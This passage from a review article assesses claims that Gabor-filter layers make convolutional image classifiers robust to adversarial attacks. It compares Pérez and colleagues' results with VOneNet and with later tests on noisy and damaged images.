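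The flip rates suggest a cause other than gradient masking. At 16/255, the attack changed 97.37% of the standard network's predictions on ImageNet and left 2.63% unchanged, yet 3.33% were correct. The attack must therefore have turned at least 0.70% of the images from wrong to right. This could happen if the program pushed images away from the network's own prediction instead of the true class, since moving away from a wrong prediction can lead to the right one by accident.

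Such accidents could explain the rises, all smaller than one point. The flip rate increased with ε for every network, as expected. Under a stricter count, any image misclassified before the attack would be a failure for the network, since an attacker could leave it unchanged. The rises are therefore weaker evidence of a failed attack than the standard VGG16's high score on CIFAR-10.

#### What the warning signs can prove

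Pérez and colleagues did not report the other checks on the list: a one-step attack, an attack without gradients, a large random search, or an ε so large that every network must fail. At the first draft's largest ε, 0.1, the Gabor VGG16 still classified 8.97% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the standard VGG16 6.80%.

A checklist alone cannot establish whether a defence is robust. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues call their own list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every item and note that some of the strongest defences do not. Still, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who built a public benchmark for robust classifiers, warn that faulty evaluations tend to overestimate robustness.

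*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test. Researchers modify the defended network so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then run their original attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support a claim that the original network is robust.

For VGG16 on the two CIFAR datasets, the scores are probably much too high, and a better attack could shrink or eliminate the gap between the standard and Gabor networks. Both networks faced the same attack, and the Gabor network may have fewer adversarial examples. But a Gabor layer that only made the gradient less useful to the attack would produce the same numbers.

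The WideResNet results on SVHN are better evidence. The network's accuracy falls from 40.27% at 2/255 to about 1% at 8/255, so the attack evidently works on it. Gabor layers raised its accuracy at 2/255 by 9.08 points.

### Choosing p on the test set

That gain of 9.08 points comes partly from choosing the best of several networks. Pérez and colleagues tried five values of p for the first layer of WideResNet, and p = 4 gave the highest accuracy at 2/255. The five networks averaged 45.16%, 4.89 points above the standard network. The search tables report accuracy on the test set, so the researchers used the same images to help choose p and to measure the final result, instead of using a separate set to choose p.

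For LeNet, the choice decided whether Gabor layers helped at all. The table shows adversarial accuracy on MNIST.

| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.04 | 4.39 | 0.44 |
| Gabor, p = 2 | 80.58 | 7.94 | 0.78 |
| Gabor, p = 3 | 62.98 | 2.22 | 0.41 |

Adding a third family lowered accuracy by 17.6 points at ε = 0.1, although it slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. The results for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 were just as erratic. At 8/255, the network scored 26.09% with one family in the second layer, 10.41% with two and 21.15% with three, while the standard network scored 18.46%. The theory does not predict such jumps, which are larger than most of the reported gains.

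Repeated training runs would show how much of this is chance. A network's robustness can vary with its random starting weights, but the authors report one figure for each setting and no spread. Even the WideResNet result depends on a single standard network. All nine Gabor versions in the search, including four with a second Gabor layer, beat its 40.27% at 2/255, which is encouraging, but if that network was unusually weak, all nine comparisons are biased in the same way.

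The authors did not always pick the most robust option. For the first layer of VGG16 on CIFAR-100, they used three families, which scored 20.05% at 8/255, although a single family scored 23.05%. They report no separate search for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, where they used the same numbers of families as on CIFAR-100. The gains on those two datasets are therefore less likely to come from selection, though the doubts about the attack on CIFAR-10 remain.

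### The missing control

Pérez and colleagues emphasise that the gains came "solely from an architectural change", but that change has several parts. A Gabor layer restricts the filters to Gabor shapes, applies the same filters to every input channel, puts a ReLU between filtering and mixing, and adds a 1 × 1 convolution. Any of these could affect robustness or make gradients less useful to an attacker.

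To separate the effect of the Gabor shape from that of the rest of the layer's design, the authors could have trained a third network with the same shared filters, ReLU and 1 × 1 convolution, but with filters free to take any shape. If it had been as robust as the Gabor network, the Gabor shape would not have been the cause. The control would have been easy to build. In the first layer of VGG16, its 24 filters would need 216 weights instead of the Gabor layer's 36 parameters, and the 4,608 mixing weights would stay the same.

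## Citations and later tests of Gabor filters, 2020 to 2026

ECCV 2020 accepted 1,360 of 5,025 submissions, about 27%, including the paper by Pérez and colleagues. Their code is public, so other groups could test the layer with little effort, but few seem to have tried. In December 2025 Crossref, which counts the references publishers send it, listed 18 citations of the paper. There appears to be no independent replication of the paper's results under adversarial attack and no published AutoAttack test of the learnable layer.

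Gaudio, Faloutsos and colleagues (2023) cite the paper as background in *ExplainFix*. They froze every spatial filter in their networks at its starting value, trained only the remaining weights on medical images, and matched or improved on the accuracy of ordinary networks. In a table, they group Gabor layers under "deep wavelet networks", which they credit with being interpretable and keeping accuracy, but not with faster training or lower memory use. The table does not cover robustness to attack.

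Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used Gabor layers as a baseline for their own method in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. They tested on images with noise, blur and similar damage, so the comparison does not measure resistance to adversarial attacks. The closest outside evidence on attacks comes from networks with fixed Gabor filters.

### VOneNet: fixed Gabor filters plus noise

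In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues published *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*. They placed a model of the primary visual cortex, called the VOneBlock, in front of an ordinary network and named the combination VOneNet. The block processes an image in three steps.

1. It applies a bank of Gabor filters. The program draws their directions, sizes and stripe widths at random from distributions measured in monkeys, then fixes them.
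2. It passes some responses through ReLU, imitating simple cells. For others it combines the power of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, imitating "complex cells", which respond to a stripe wherever it lies within a small area.
3. It adds random noise that grows with the response, because the firing of real neurons varies more when they fire more.

Only the layers behind the block learn, whereas Pérez and colleagues trained their Gabor parameters and added no noise.

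Dapello and colleagues attacked VOneNet on ImageNet using PGD with 64 steps. VOneNet's noise makes each gradient partly random, so they followed the usual practice of averaging the gradient over many random draws. VOneNet's accuracy, averaged over several kinds and strengths of attack, was 51.1%, compared with 52.3% for a network with adversarial training. VOneNet therefore seemed to offer nearly the same protection without the extra computation needed to generate attacks during training.

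Machiraju and colleagues broke the average into its parts and found much less favourable results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

| Attack strength (ε) | VOneNet's accuracy minus that of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|
| 1/1020 | +1.1 points |
| 1/255 | −25 points |
| 4/255 | −33.58 points |

VOneNet led only at an attack strength of 1/1020, a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the attacked image in that format would round the change away. The comparison at this strength also favoured VOneNet because the other network had trained against attacks 16 times as large (4/255), and such training usually lowers accuracy on nearly unaltered images.

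### Why the 2021 review found so little it could compare

Machiraju and colleagues reviewed seven biologically inspired defences, including VOneNet, but did not discuss Pérez and colleagues' paper. They concluded that differences in datasets, attacks and measures made it very hard to judge whether any single biological component helped. For example, one of the seven studies used only seven PGD steps, and another gave neither the number of steps nor the attack strength. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, increasing the steps from seven to 20 had lowered accuracy by about five points.

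The reviewers asked researchers to rule out gradient masking and to remove each biological component, or replace it with a simpler one, to see whether it contributes. They also wanted studies to check that the component works for the reason that inspired it, and to use the same ε in training and testing for any comparison with adversarial training. Pérez and colleagues' 200 steps and ten restarts compare well with those in most of the studies in the review, but without a control that uses unrestricted filters, their experiments would not pass the test of removing or replacing each component.

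Machiraju and colleagues still judged that noise and feedback connections "clearly" increase robustness, which is more confident than their criticism of the evidence allows. They also noted that nobody knew whether VOneNet's brain-like noise was better than ordinary random noise, and suggested swapping one for the other.

### The 2023 test without the noise

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) made that swap and also removed the noise. They replaced the first layer of a three-layer convolutional network with the VOneBlock and trained the network on CIFAR-10. Their attacks used ε = 8/255, the strength at which Pérez and colleagues had reported 30.11% for VGG16 with Gabor layers. PGD took 20 steps of 2/255 and averaged ten gradients at every step. They also ran AutoAttack's version for networks with random components.

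For comparison, they replaced the Gabor filters with fixed filters that had random weights. They also tried a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters, which are wave patterns that fade out much as Gabor filters do. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each figure is an average over three training runs, except those for the adversarially trained network.

| First layer | Noise | No attack | One-step attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
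|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gabor | None | 64.42 | 1.51 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Fixed Gabor | Constant size (0.35) | 63.01 | 1.74 | 0.01 | 7.22 |
| Fixed Gabor | Grows with response, simplified | 63.44 | 7.14 | 0.71 | 10.55 |
| Fixed Gabor | VOneNet's own | 58.66 | 18.07 | 9.47 | 27.57 |
| Fixed random | None | 68.66 | 2.73 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| Fixed random | VOneNet's own | 68.26 | 5.81 | 0.07 | 11.26 |
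| Scattering transform | None | 76.44 | 6.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Scattering transform | Constant size (0.15) | 50.83 | 26.38 | 24.03 | 41.43 |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | None | 58.07 | 33.94 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

Without noise, the Gabor filters gave no protection. The network classified 0.93% of the images correctly under PGD and none under AutoAttack, and a network with random filters did no worse. This comparison is close to the control missing from Pérez and colleagues' experiments, because the two first layers differed mainly in the shape of their filters. But both networks scored zero under AutoAttack, so an attack of this size could not have revealed a small advantage for either.

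The complete VOneBlock kept 9.47% accuracy under PGD, slightly below the 10% that a network gets by always predicting the same class. Every noisy network in the table had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. An attacker can use whichever works better, so the lower figure is more reliable. The lower figure was 24.03% for the noisy scattering network and 26.18% for the adversarially trained one. Even the lower figures could be too high for the noisy networks, because ten samples may be too few to average out the randomness in the gradient.

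Su and Kempe conclude that no part of the VOneBlock works alone. With VOneNet's noise added, accuracy under PGD was 9.47% with Gabor filters but only 0.07% with random filters, so the Gabor filters seem to contribute something when noise is present. Alternatively, the noise may have been too weak relative to the random filters' responses to have much effect. Adding it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.76 points in the Gabor network but by only 0.40 points in the random-filter network.

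#### What fixed filters can tell us about learned ones

A learnable Gabor layer can learn any of the filters in a fixed bank. Su and Kempe's result therefore rules out the simplest version of the biological argument, that a first layer is robust because its filters are Gabor filters. Ordinary training does not push the parameters towards robust values, because the classification loss rewards accuracy on unaltered images. Pérez and colleagues' penalty does so by making the filters narrower, but Su and Kempe did not test a similar penalty.

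Su and Kempe also used a much smaller network than Pérez and colleagues and attacked it only at 8/255. Pérez and colleagues' more convincing gain was for WideResNet on SVHN at 2/255, and by 8/255 that network had almost no accuracy left to compare. A learned layer could therefore protect against weak attacks and still score zero in Su and Kempe's test.

Learning the filters is unlikely to explain the gap between 30.11% and 0.93% on CIFAR-10, though. Pérez and colleagues' standard VGG16, which had no Gabor filters, scored 23.63%, whereas Su and Kempe report that their ordinary network had no robustness. Most of the gap therefore exists without Gabor layers, and it probably comes from differences in the networks or the attacks.

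### Other ways to build a robust first layer

Some later researchers kept the idea of a protective first layer but dropped the Gabor filters. In *First line of defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024) combined an increased number of large filters with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small area. They placed this layer at the front of ResNet, VGG and EfficientNet networks. They report higher adversarial accuracy than earlier architectures designed to be robust without adversarial training, and results competitive with adversarial training.

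Their layer weakens an image's fine detail, which can contain much of an adversarial change. If the gains hold up under strong attacks, a first layer can improve robustness without Gabor filters. A Gabor layer might also work partly by removing detail, but a filter that has collapsed to a single point, as LeNet's did, removes none.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment that added noise to one layer of a network at a time. Under AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, noise worked best in the first or second layer. With second-layer noise and an attack strength of 0.10, accuracy was 54% when the noise was correlated between units and 26% when every unit received independent noise of the same size. In the first layer, independent noise with a different size for each unit did best, at 56%. These results support VOneNet's placement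 of its noise, but they are not evidence about Gabor filters.

### Noise, blur and unfamiliar images

Researchers also call a network robust if it stays accurate on images that are noisy, blurred or unlike its training images. Such images aren't designed to fool the network, so a network can handle them well and still fail under attack. For instance, Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers withstood heavy random noise far better than small adversarial changes.

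Gabor filters have a better record on noisy and damaged images. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, found that filters modelled on biological vision helped networks tolerate noise and generalise to new kinds of image, but the choice of filters seems to matter. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) tests two versions of a VOneNet-like network on damaged images, one with Gabor parameters drawn from measurements in primates and the other with parameters spread evenly over a range. As the title indicates, the improvement depended on matching the biology. Training a Gabor layer for accuracy does not guarantee such a match.

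Yang and colleagues' comparison fits this pattern. They tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet's test images with added noise, blur, contrast changes and other damage.

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2 |
| Gabor layers | 37.5 |
| VOneNet | 40.3 |
| Early layers frozen early in training | 42.5 |
| Early layers reset to an earlier state | 43.1 |

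Gabor layers lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while VOneNet raised it by 1.1. VOneNet's noise could explain the difference as easily as its choice of filters. Yang and colleagues also describe the filters in Pérez and colleagues' paper as "handcrafted", although training adjusts them. If Yang and colleagues fixed the filters in their own version, the 37.5% figure does not measure the learnable layer. The comparison omits accuracy on undamaged images, so the Gabor network may have been a slightly worse classifier in general.

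The last two rows of the table show Yang and colleagues' own methods, which are based on their finding that a network's early layers respond more consistently to damaged images at the start of training than at the end. One method stops updating these layers after a few epochs (passes through the training images) while the rest of the network keeps learning. The other resets them to a saved early state and then trains them very slowly.

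In a smaller test with ResNet-18, they froze the early layers at various points between epoch 0, when the filters still have their random starting weights, and epoch 40. Freezing at any of these points beat ordinary training on damaged images, and freezing earlier worked slightly better. Limiting what the early layers can learn may therefore help with damaged images even if the filters don't resemble the visual cortex. Gabor layers also limit learning in this way, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same explanation applies to them, or whether it extends to attacks.

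Motasem Alfarra, a co-author of the Gabor paper now at Qualcomm AI Research in Amsterdam, has since moved towards the problem of unfamiliar images. He lists among his interests the safety of large language models and domain shifts, which are differences between the training data and the data a model later receives. As remedies for these shifts, he names continual learning and test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model while it is in use.
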